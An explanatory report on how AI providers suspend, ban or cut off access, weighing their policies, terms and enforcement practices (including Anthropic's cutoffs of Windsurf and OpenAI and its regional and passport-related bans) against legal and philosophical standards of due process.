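# Due process, appeals and transparency when AI providers cut off access

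## AI providers' power to cut off access, and the elements of fair procedure

An AI provider is a company that offers the use of an AI model, usually over the internet. Many of the best-known models are hosted, meaning that they run on servers belonging to the provider or a cloud partner, and whoever runs the servers can refuse users' requests. A cutoff is any decision by a provider that ends or blocks access to a model, for one person, an organisation, a region or everybody. Providers use cutoffs to stop fraud, abuse and dangerous uses of their models. They can also cut off access by mistake, to hurt a competitor or under government pressure, and the person who loses access may have no way of knowing why. Lawyers have long used the term "due process" for the safeguards against misuse of this kind of power, which are notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial person to decide.

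### How access to a hosted model works

People reach a hosted model by several routes. With a consumer account, a person signs up, accepts the provider's terms and types into a chat window. With a business account, an organisation pays and its administrator adds the staff, so an employee's access depends on the organisation's standing with the provider as well as on their own login. A programming interface (API) lets software send requests, each with a secret key that identifies the paying account. Firms build products on APIs, and their customers may never learn which model they are using. A cloud company may also resell the model alongside its storage and computing services, in which case the reseller and the provider may each be able to stop the service.

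Access works in much the same way on every route. A request arrives at a server, the server checks the login or key, the model runs, and the answer goes back. The user never has a copy of the model. To cut someone off, the provider changes a record so that the check fails, and the next request gets an error message instead of an answer.

A developer has less power to cut off access once it has published a model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without using the developer's servers. The developer can take down the download page or sue someone for breaking the licence, but existing copies will still work and their owners can pass them on. Many people lack the hardware and use a released model through a hosting firm. That firm can cut them off as any provider can, though they may then be able to use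 the same model through another host.

### From a warning to the withdrawal of a model

Cutoffs differ in how much they take away and in how many people they reach.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | One account | Access continues, but the user learns that the provider suspects a violation |
| Suspension | One account | Access stops for a time, or until a review |
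| Termination | One account | Access ends for good |
| Hold on an organisation | All members of a business account | Members lose access through that organisation |
| Regional block | Everyone in a country or territory | The provider does not offer the service there |
| Withdrawal | All users of one model | The model goes out of service |

A warning is the step before a cutoff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, the published list of permitted and forbidden uses. It warns customers of its programming interface when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds. A firm with thousands of end users can therefore get a warning over conduct that none of its staff took part in.

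The categories in the table overlap. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban, so a regional restriction can lead to an individual ban. The company may also pause an organisation for unusual activity while a member's own account remains in good standing. People with banned consumer accounts can still log in to delete them or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

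Some measures restrict particular content or features rather than the whole account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists blocks on sharing particular content and limits on who can find a custom version of ChatGPT in the company's store. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation, earlier violations and legal requirements when it chooses a measure. How severe a measure sounds is a poor guide to the harm it does. A two-day hold on a hospital's account could disrupt the work of everyone who relies on it, which may be far more harmful than permanently banning a hobbyist.

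### Why the power is useful and why it is dangerous

The argument for letting AI providers cut off access is that nobody can foresee every use of a model before its release. If someone uses a hosted model for fraud or to plan an attack, the provider can stop that user within minutes, without a court order and without affecting anyone else. If the model itself turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the provider can withdraw it from everyone at once. The provider can also reverse a cutoff that proves wrong, which makes acting early less reckless. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of these things. Cutting off access gives only partial protection, since a banned user may open another account or go to another company, but it is one of the few controls that still works after a model has reached the public.

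The same features make the power dangerous. An automated system can close an innocent person's account as quickly as a guilty one's. The company that closes it has typically written the rule, looked for the violation and judged the evidence, and it will also hear the appeal. Some of its business customers may compete with it, which gives it a reason to interpret its rules strictly against them. A government that cannot lawfully silence a critic might find it easier to press a company to cut off the critic's access. And the more work people and firms move onto a model, the more its provider can demand of them because it can end the service.

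### Arbitrary power and non-domination

Even if a provider uses this power carefully for years, it may hold it on terms that should worry its customers. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit defends the idea, rooted in the Roman republic, that freedom means non-domination, or not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. He contrasts this with Isaiah Berlin's view that a choice is free if nobody interferes with any of its options, which Berlin pictured as all the doors being open. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if the doorkeeper never does so, people pass only because he lets them, and Pettit calls this standby control. His modern example is an employer, perhaps a corporate body, that can legally fire an employee at will.

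The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, and so suffers less and less interference. On Berlin's view, the slave becomes freer as he learns. Many people find this absurd because the master's power over him has not changed. A chatbot user has far less at stake than a slave but is in a partly similar position. Someone who has worked out which phrasings trigger a provider's filters will be interrupted less often but will still depend just as much on the provider's goodwill.

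Not all power over others is arbitrary in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arbitrary power from both random power and discretion. A slave's master may be entirely predictable and still hold arbitrary power. The US central bank has wide discretion over monetary policy, but it does not dominate anyone so long as it is accountable for how it pursues known goals by permitted means. Philosophers have proposed two tests. On the procedural test, power is less arbitrary the more reliably its holder has to keep to effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned. On the democratic test, the people affected must control the power, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice. If Bob then refuses her a drink, he is following her instructions.

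Users of a hosted model are rarely in Andrea's position, so a provider could more plausibly pass the procedural test, though it is still demanding. "Reliably" means that the constraint must hold when circumstances change, and a policy that a company can rewrite overnight or ignore without consequence does not provide that. Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it without having to give reasons or answer to those affected, so the wording of a policy also matters. OpenAI writes that after an enforcement action it "may notify you with details and reasons", which leaves it free not to.

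Both tests leave out whether a decision was just. A provider that bans a real fraudster without explaining why or hearing a reply has reached the right result by arbitrary means. Good procedure also doesn't make a usage policy just if the policy forbids too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical community that regulates life down to the tiniest detail, always by known and non-arbitrary rules, and few people would want to live there.

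Critics since William Paley in 1785 have objected that non-domination is just an obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, a provider that almost never bans anyone wrongly already gives its users everything they could ask for. Pettit replies that a person can be secure because the master is kind, and that republicans aim to reduce the master's power over that person, whatever the master's character. They can do this by curbing the power itself or by making the person less dependent on the master. Dependence matters a good deal in a market, because a casual user who can switch to a rival chatbot in an afternoon has little to fear from any one company, while a firm that has spent a year building on one model has much more.

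It is debatable whether Pettit's theory covers access to AI. He wants to protect basic liberties, which are those a person needs to function in their own society, and he leaves each society to identify them according to its customs and technology. Pettit (2006) derived constraints on property, exchange and regulation from the theory, but did not treat commerce itself as suspect. He still holds that corporations can dominate people, and he lists consumers, along with workers and spouses, among those who may need special legal rights against a stronger party.

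Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for governments, under which people who lose out from a law should have reason to think they were unlucky and no reason to conclude that a hostile or indifferent will was behind it. He did not write the test for companies, but it describes well what a banned user might want from one. A user who knows the rule and the evidence, and has had a reply from a person with no stake in the outcome, can put a bad result down to bad luck in a way that a user who gets a form email cannot.

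### The elements of a fair hearing

Lawyers have worked out in some detail what such a process contains. The American federal judge Henry Friendly (1975), in *Some Kind of Hearing*, drew up a list that lawyers still use, both for its contents and for its order of priority:

1. an unbiased tribunal;
2. notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it;
3. an opportunity to argue against it;
4. the right to present evidence and call witnesses;
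5. the right to know the opposing evidence;
6. the right to cross-examine opposing witnesses;
7. a decision based only on the evidence presented;
8. the opportunity to have a lawyer;
9. a record of the evidence;
10. written findings of fact and reasons.

No court requires all ten elements in every case. The minimum in US law is notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision-maker, and judges add others as the case demands. Several of the ten would poorly suit disputes over chat accounts. Cross-examination, for example, is of little use when the only evidence is that software scored a prompt as dangerous. Access to the opposing evidence is easy to provide and valuable in many cases, because an innocent user who can see the flagged conversation can often explain it in a sentence.

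An unbiased tribunal is the hardest element for a company to supply, and legal scholars have given it special weight. Nathanson (1979), in *From Dr. Bonham to Ms. Horowitz*, reports that Friendly suggested a right of appeal to a private, impartial individual, entirely outside the system, might make up for the lack of many other safeguards. Nathanson wondered whether anyone could recruit enough such people and whether the institutions would trust them. Redish and Marshall (1986), in *Adjudicatory Independence and the Values of Procedural Due Process*, went further, arguing that an independent adjudicator is necessary for due process whatever the other safeguards, and perhaps sufficient. By that standard, an appeal that goes back to the company's own staff lacks the most important element of due process.

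### How much procedure a case deserves

The usual legal method for deciding how many of these safeguards a person should get comes from a dispute over disability payments. George Eldridge began receiving US disability benefits in 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it had tentatively found his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and invited more information. Eldridge disputed the finding in writing, but the agency confirmed it and the payments stopped. He then sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to an evidentiary hearing before they stopped. Two lower courts agreed.

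The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote that due process has no fixed content and that courts should generally weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any added safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the added safeguard.

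Powell put no numbers on these, but a rough sum shows how they interact. Suppose that a human check would cut wrongful bans from four in every hundred decisions to one. If a wrongful ban costs a student 200 dollars, the check saves an average of six dollars a case, and a provider might reasonably find it too expensive. If the ban costs a firm 500,000 dollars, the same check saves 15,000 dollars a case and is cheap at almost any price. (The figures are invented.)

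The earlier rulings that Powell reviewed required different amounts of procedure. Before the state cut off welfare payments, the recipient was entitled to something close to a trial. For the loss of a driving licence, a preliminary inquiry into probable fault was enough. A federal employee facing dismissal got notice, a copy of the charge, time to write a reply and a chance to appear in person, with a full hearing only afterwards. Eldridge could see the evidence in his file and answer it before he lost anything, although lawyers remember *Mathews* as the case that limited hearings. Afterwards he could have asked for a fresh reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally review by a court. If he had won at any stage, he would have received the missed payments.

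A provider might close a student's chat account because she asked about toxic chemicals. She has a real but modest interest in keeping it, since she would lose her saved conversations and perhaps some work before a deadline, but could probably use another service. The risk of error could be considerable, because a chemistry student and a poisoner might ask the same question. If the provider told her which rule and which conversation led to the ban, and a person then reviewed her reply, many mistakes would be caught with little effort. A hearing before the ban would be much harder to justify for a company with millions of accounts, particularly if a real poisoner could keep using the service in the meantime. These factors support acting first in serious cases, then explaining promptly and reviewing on request. In milder cases, a warning would be enough.

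For a firm whose product runs on the model, by contrast, the factors favour notice and a chance to answer before the cutoff, with an exception for emergencies and a quick hearing after any emergency suspension. When the provider disables the firm's key, the product stops for every customer, and reinstatement a week later does not bring back those who left. Eldridge could have recovered his back payments, but a firm cannot recover lost trade unless a contract provides for it. The risk of error is also different, because the offender may be a single end user whom the firm could have removed itself had it known. Advance notice with enough detail to identify that person would therefore be very useful, and a provider has far fewer business customers than individual ones to notify. How much delay a safety team can accept is a separate and harder question.

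AI providers are weakest on impartiality, and the balancing method has a gap there. Barnett (2019) points out in *Some Kind of Hearing Officer* that the Supreme Court has never applied the *Mathews* test to the requirement of an impartial adjudicator. Redish and Marshall would say that impartiality should not be balanced at all, because procedure may be flexible only above a fixed minimum that includes an independent decision-maker.

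### Public duties and private standards

Friendly's list and the *Mathews* factors do not directly bind AI companies. Powell wrote that due process "imposes constraints on governmental decisions" that deprive people of liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment applies it to the federal government and the Fourteenth to the states. A private provider that closes an account without notice or explanation may be behaving badly, but it does not ordinarily violate the Constitution. Outsiders can still use the list and the factors to judge whether a company's conduct is legitimate, and a statute or contract can turn some of them into obligations. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this for online services within its scope.

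The ideal of a fair hearing long ago spread beyond government. Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, observed that it had reached many areas of life where the Constitution does not require it, on the simple basis that people whom a decision is about to harm have a right to know why and to respond. He connected its spread with large institutions in which responsibility for decisions is sometimes uncertain, a description that fits an automated ban rather well. An AI provider may fairly ask why a private business should meet standards designed for the state, since it owns the servers, its customers agreed to its terms, and most of them can leave. Those points carry weight where leaving is easy.

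Contracts can provide procedural protections that the Constitution does not. A large customer may be able to negotiate a notice period, a named contact or an outside arbitrator, and a court can hold the provider to its promise. A consumer who clicks "accept" generally takes the terms as written, and an old argument about due process is relevant to those terms. Some American lawyers have held that due process is whatever procedure the legislature chose to provide. Redish and Marshall replied that the guarantee would then place no limit on the legislature, and they cited the Supreme Court's 1855 ruling that Congress could not make any process due process "by its mere will". Similarly, a company that reserves the right to close any account at its sole discretion can keep its contract without giving anyone a fair procedure.

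## Published rules and the grounds for a cutoff

A provider can fairly accuse a user of breaking a rule only if the user could have read it. The large providers all publish rules, usually in several documents. Besides a usage policy, they have terms of service, the contract that sets out when the provider may end access, how it can change the rules and what it owes if it makes a mistake. Some providers also list the countries they serve. The terms usually make the other documents part of the contract, so a user who violates any of them breaches the contract.

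### What developers forbade in 2024

Acceptable use policies differed widely in the spring of 2024. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 companies and research groups that develop large, general-purpose models. He read them line by line and recorded 127 distinct categories of forbidden use. No category appeared in all 30 policies. Disinformation and harassment were the most common, each appearing in 26 policies, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children, each in 21. Only seven policies mentioned weapons. Anthropic's policy had 69 categories, OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each, and the start-up Writer's had 14.

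Those counts measure how detailed a policy is more than how strict it is. Klyman ticked a category only where a policy referred to it explicitly, so a developer with just a general ban on illegal activity got no tick for weapons, although its rule covered most arms dealing. Detail still helps users learn in advance what might get them banned. But Klyman found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies, and that they alone decided what counted as acceptable use. Some also used the policies to keep competitors or particular industries off their models.

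### What has changed since

Anthropic now revises its policy every year. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* (2025) announced a new section on hacking and sabotage of computer networks, which the company added because of the risks from agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The current version, *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on 12 November 2026. It contains six separate prohibitions on weapons, from explosives to targeting software, and sets safety requirements for anyone who connects Claude to machinery. A new section covers fake news sites and networks of false accounts. Anthropic had already banned these, but its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) acknowledges that the rules were scattered across several sections and easy to miss.

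Anthropic has loosened some rules. It no longer has a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by political campaigns, and it no longer lists journalism as a high-risk use, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). It has also added a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", but a user who swears at a chatbot has no obvious way of knowing when that would break the rule.

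Ordinary people can break such a policy without noticing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits erotic chats, submitting AI-assisted work without proper attribution, and violating any applicable law, among other things. A student who hands in an unattributed AI-assisted essay violates the same policy as someone designing a nerve agent, and Anthropic may respond to either with anything from a warning to termination. Because far more people break the rules than Anthropic will ever pursue, users' protection depends on how it chooses which violations to act on, and Anthropic does not explain that in the policy.

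OpenAI and Google publish shorter rules. OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts lists scams, self-harm, child exploitation and a few other categories, including "other inappropriate or illegal content". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, revised in December 2024, groups its bans under four headings and allows exceptions for educational, scientific and artistic work. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, so its public list does not bind everyone equally.

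### How much discretion the terms reserve

In an older version of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to act "if we discover" a violation. It now reserves that right "if we suspect that you may have violated" the policy, a much lower bar. Beyond that, Anthropic promises different things to individuals in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) than to businesses in its *Commercial Terms of Service*.

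| | Individual users | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| Ending access for good | At any time, without notice | 30 days' notice, or at once if the law forbids the service |
| Suspension | At any time, without notice | On a reasonable belief that there is a breach, an attack, a legal bar or a material rise in cost |
| Notice of a suspension | None promised | "Reasonable efforts" to give written notice |
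| Changes to the terms | At Anthropic's discretion | After 30 days, or at once if the law changes |
| Most that Anthropic will pay | Six months' payments or 100 dollars, whichever is more | Twelve months' fees, but nothing for a suspension |

A business accused of a material breach has 30 days to fix it and keep its contract. Anthropic can suspend the customer for the same conduct without waiting 30 days, and the terms set no maximum length for a suspension. A firm could therefore keep its contract but have no working product to sell. Cost is also a ground for a cutoff, and a customer can become expensive to serve without doing anything wrong.

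Other providers have accepted tighter limits. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* of December 2024 tie suspension to a breach, a legal duty or a risk of harm, and promise 30 days' notice of changes that materially disadvantage users. Google's *Terms of Service* of May 2024 go further. Google promises, when reasonably possible, to warn users, describe its reason and let them respond before it acts, unless doing so would cause harm, break the law or compromise an investigation. Google decides what is reasonably possible, which weakens the promise. Still, its standard contract, used by billions of people, includes notice and a chance to respond, both near the top of Friendly's list.

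Anthropic's consumer terms would have let it introduce the 2026 usage policy without notice, but it announced the policy on 8 October, five weeks before it took effect. Pettit would point out that this notice depended on the company's goodwill.

Under Anthropic's usage policy, a business that uses Claude to recommend suspending a student, closing a credit line or disciplining a worker must have a qualified person review the recommendation, and must tell the person concerned that AI played a part. The policy contains no matching promise to people whom Anthropic itself cuts off.

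### Four grounds, one power

The reasons for which providers cut people off fall into four groups:

- safety, meaning uses that could hurt people, such as building weapons, spreading malware or exploiting children;
- legal compliance, which includes sanctions, export controls and age limits;
- fraud and payment, which includes stolen cards, unpaid bills and accounts that software creates in bulk;
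- commercial protection, which includes competing products, unauthorised resale and training another model on the provider's outputs.

Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms". This rule protects the company's commercial interests, and a journalist hostile to Anthropic might wonder how broadly it applies.

Several rules support cutoffs on more than one ground. Anthropic requires consumers to be at least 18, and OpenAI may deactivate the accounts of people who do not verify their identity or age when asked. Users in Italy have 60 days to complete the age check, after which OpenAI disables their accounts until they do. Age checks mainly help providers comply with the law, but identity checks can also expose a card thief, a banned user who has come back or a customer in an unsupported country.

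Resale rules also serve mixed purposes, because a reseller can undercut the provider and let banned people back in. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI began screening services that connect users directly to its models. These services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

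The provider cuts off access in the same way whatever the ground. Under a single heading, "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", Anthropic lists stolen payment methods, attempts to bypass safeguards, access from unsupported regions, unauthorised resale and training on Claude's outputs. If the company tells a user only that they violated the usage policy, the user cannot know whether it suspects them of making a bomb, paying with a stolen card or using Claude from an unsupported region.

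Different grounds for a cutoff call for different procedures. A safety emergency can justify cutting off access before reviewing the decision. When a bill is unpaid, the provider can usually wait a few days, and documents will settle the dispute. The case for an independent decision-maker is strongest when the grounds are commercial, because the provider may be judging a rival in its own interest. A provider that never states its ground can cut off a customer over a commercial dispute as quickly as it would in a safety emergency, without anyone being able to object.

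### Two competitors lose access to Claude

Anthropic's rule against building competing products is older than its best-known disputes with competitors. Its March 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud already barred them from using Claude "to build a competing product or service" (Anthropic, 2024). The current commercial terms keep those words and add a ban on resale. Read literally, the rule would cover many of Anthropic's customers, because they use Claude to build chatbots, coding tools and agents, which Anthropic also sells.

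Windsurf, one such customer, made a coding assistant that let programmers choose among several models, including Claude. In May 2025 news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about three billion dollars. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models with less than five days' notice. He said that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. While it was short of capacity, Windsurf looked for more at other hosts and withdrew the models from users on its free plan. Programmers could still connect Windsurf to Claude with their own API keys.

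Anthropic replied that it was giving priority to lasting partnerships. Two days after Mohan's post, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said at a TechCrunch event that the company was short of computing power and it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Both reasons may well have been true, since a company short of computing power has to turn some customers away and will naturally start with one that its main rival is about to own.

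Anthropic did not publicly accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. It also gave far less notice than the 30 days its standard terms now require for ending a contract without cause. The companies have not published their contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether it allowed a cutoff on such short notice. The takeover that prompted the cutoff later fell through.

Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, and this time it cited a rule. *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (Robison, 2025), published in Wired, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety. An Anthropic spokesman said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of the terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in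 the industry, and called the decision disappointing because its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The two accounts hardly contradict each other, since OpenAI defended testing and Anthropic objected to product development. OpenAI could not easily complain about the rule either, because its own terms forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. But testing and development overlap. An engineer who learns from a benchmark that a rival's model writes better code will try to improve their own. The commercial terms do not specify how much of this is acceptable, and the company that decides has the most to gain from a strict reading. OpenAI had its own models to fall back on and could argue its case in the press. A ten-person start-up accused under the same clause would probably have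 neither advantage.

### Ownership, region and passports

Rules about location also raise the question of motive. In 2025, Anthropic already refused to sell its services to companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" in a statement reported by RTÉ. Some groups got around this by using subsidiaries in other countries, until Anthropic closed that route in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any firm more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as firms the rule could affect. The lawyer Nicholas Cook, quoted in Dawn's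 *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

Anthropic gave both safety and commercial reasons for blocking Chinese-controlled firms. It argued that authoritarian governments could compel such firms to share data or to help their armies and intelligence services. It also warned that developers could use distillation, training their own models on Claude's answers, and then compete with American companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reported that Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which suggests that the security argument was not merely cover for the commercial one.

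The November 2026 update excludes any entity headquartered or registered in an unsupported region, and any entity that people or organisations there control or majority-own. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it could seem like a new rule to a company in Cyprus whose majority owner is a private person living in Moscow, because the 2025 announcement gave only corporate owners as its example. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) notes that the citizenship and location of a firm's staff make no difference. The newspaper also attributes the change to Anthropic's preparations for a stock market listing. Anthropic's own announcement instead cited Claude's new capabilities, customer feedback and recent patterns of misuse.

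Individual users have had more trouble working out how the rules apply to them. People in Russia began to report bans on 1 October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One user had paid 200 dollars a month for over a year and had connected through a server in Helsinki. Using Claude from Russia broke a published rule, even if Anthropic had accepted the user's payments for a long time.

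Complaints at the end of the month fitted the rule less well. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described people who lost access immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals associated with your account" that violated its usage policy. The team added that staff had confirmed the finding, but it did not identify which rule the signals violated.

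Anthropic has confirmed that it asks some users for an identity document, and sometimes a selfie, as part of security, safety and compliance checks. On 30 October, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality alone was the reason for the bans. By then, Anthropic had not answered the specific complaints, and no one had established that the letter was genuine. Anthropic's published rules concern where people live and who owns a company, and do not name Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension.

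EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected stories from holders of Chinese passports, some of whom kept their access after a check while others lost it. One user passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, the day the new policy took effect. These are users' own stories, and Anthropic had released no totals.

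The mixed results suggest that Anthropic does not ban people purely by nationality, at least not Chinese citizens. More likely, it treats a passport from an unsupported country as a sign that the holder lives there, unless something else proves otherwise. That would fit Meduza's report that those banned included people abroad who had no residence permit. Some of them may also have used Claude from Russia in the past. If Anthropic does presume residence from a passport, it has an unpublished rule about proof of residence, which the man in New Zealand could perhaps have satisfied by sending a copy of his visa.

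### Whether detailed rules help abusers

The main argument against publishing such details is that they help abusers get around the rules. This is a real problem for some rules. If a provider bars firms with more than 50 per cent Chinese ownership, a Chinese owner can reduce its stake to 49 per cent. If it permits security research that the owner of a system has authorised, a hacker can claim to have permission. If it always gives two warnings before a ban, an abuser can break the rules twice without being banned.

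Providers can deal with each of these problems without hiding the rule. Anthropic combines its ownership threshold with a broader test of control, so a company cannot avoid the rule through a sale that changes ownership only on paper. It also runs programmes through which users doing sensitive security and biology work can apply for adjusted safeguards. A provider that publishes a scale of escalating penalties can say that it will skip the milder ones in serious cases.

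Publishing the regional rule mostly encourages people to comply, whereas publishing the signals used to enforce it would mostly help them cheat. In *The Algorithm Game*, legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) note that an algorithm usually cannot observe the quality it is meant to judge, so it relies on proxies. People game the system when they change the proxy without changing the underlying quality. A Russian programmer who learns of the rule and moves to Tbilisi has complied with it, while one who stays in Moscow and connects through Helsinki has changed only the signal.

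A provider can therefore publish the rule, the factors it weighs and its escalating penalties, and keep its detection signals secret. OpenAI already names the factors it considers when choosing an enforcement measure. Anthropic names its possible penalties but does not match them to violations. Anthropic could state, for instance, that sexual abuse of children leads to immediate termination and that spam normally leads to a warning first, without revealing how it detects either.

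Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model in which people adjust their behaviour to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. It shows that when people have to guess a hidden rule from other people's results, the algorithm under some conditions makes more mistakes than it would with an open rule. The model fits loan applicants better than determined criminals, but most chatbot users are closer to loan applicants. An innocent person with one account has only one chance to guess right, unlike a professional abuser who can lose a few of a hundred accounts to find out where the line is.

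Rules and signals are not always easy to separate. Someone who learns that they lost access under the regional rule also learns that their attempt to hide their location failed. Revealing this seems to do little harm, because the user probably suspected as much. Distillation is a harder case. A developer training a model on Claude's answers and a firm testing its own product may both send huge numbers of similar requests, and the pattern of those requests may be the only evidence of their purpose. If the provider described in detail what it treats as suspicious, it would show the distiller how to spread the work across accounts. In such cases, the provider could reasonably name the rule and the general kind of conduct and ask the customer what the requests were for, without disclosing the specific figures it relies on.

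## How violations are detected and bans decided

Providers keep most of their detection signals secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an outline of what happens between a suspicious prompt and a ban. The fullest is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which the company released in April, two months after a mass shooting in Canada by someone whose account it had banned. Under the process it describes, software flags an account, a trained reviewer looks at it, and OpenAI then bans the user, investigates further or drops the case.

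### What sets off a flag

The simplest detection tool is hash-matching. A program turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. A match is strong evidence, because different pictures rarely produce the same hash and nobody has to guess what the user meant. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, hash-matching accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports the company sent to the US clearing house for child-abuse material in the first half of 2026. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images.

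A classifier is a model trained on examples to score how likely a text or image is to break a rule. The provider chooses the score at which it flags an account. A lower threshold catches more people who are planning a poisoning, but it also flags more chemistry students with legitimate questions. OpenAI also uses blocklists and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The company notes that some risks become clear only over one long conversation or several separate ones. Software that checks one message at a time will miss those risks, but checking months of history gives it much more material to misclassify.

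Payment, device and location data can reveal that one person is running many accounts or connecting from an unsupported country. Companies have disclosed little about how they weigh this evidence. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card around 2 November 2026. On 8 November, users reported a wave of bans, some without an email notice. Many of those affected had resold API credit, shared accounts or subscribed through low-price countries, but others said they had only used ChatGPT for themselves. OpenAI had made no public statement when the article appeared, so any link between the new limits and the bans is a guess.

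Providers also act on tips. OpenAI accepts reports from users and will tell them, "as appropriate", whether it took action. Some larger investigations at both OpenAI and Anthropic started with a lead from another company or a research group.

### Who decides

OpenAI's reviewers read the flagged exchange, the conversations around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The company says it uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user intended. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

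Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar six-step process for organised misuse. Investigators detect the activity, study it, work out who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned. Few accounts can get this much attention. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, and a person is very unlikely to have reviewed each one first.

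OpenAI's descriptions differ on how often a person reviews flagged content. In its April statement, OpenAI says trained personnel assess an account or conversation whenever the system flags one. On its general moderation page, updated six days later, it says its team "may review flagged content". Both could be accurate if the April statement mainly describes cases of suspected violence. None of these descriptions includes the share of bans that a person approved, how long reviewers spend on a case or how often they overrule the software. A banned user can learn from them that human review exists, but not whether a person reviewed their case. The companies also don't state which penalty each violation carries.

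### How a ban spreads

When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. It does not explain how it decides that two accounts belong to the same person. A shared laptop or family credit card can link the accounts of several innocent people as well as multiple accounts held by one abuser.

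When a provider bans a business, it can cut off people whose only connection is their employer. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous poster, alpinisme, described how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up in April 2026 to emails suspending their Claude accounts. Each email offered an individual appeal, so the poster first searched their own recent activity for a cause. Colleagues realised that Anthropic had banned the whole organisation only when they compared notes on Slack. The poster wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites were to blame. A day and a half later, the company was still waiting for an answer.

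Meanwhile, the firm's API keys, which it paid for separately, kept working, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill. The administrators could not see what the keys were being used for because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. If this single, unverified account is accurate, the ban was poor security as well as unfair, since a real offender with an API key could have carried on while the administrators responsible for supervising them were locked out.

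Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* gives no test for when one employee's conduct justifies cutting off everyone else.

### What bans have stopped

Most of the public evidence that bans work comes from the companies' own threat reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since February 2024. In 2026, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, only some of its bans in that period.

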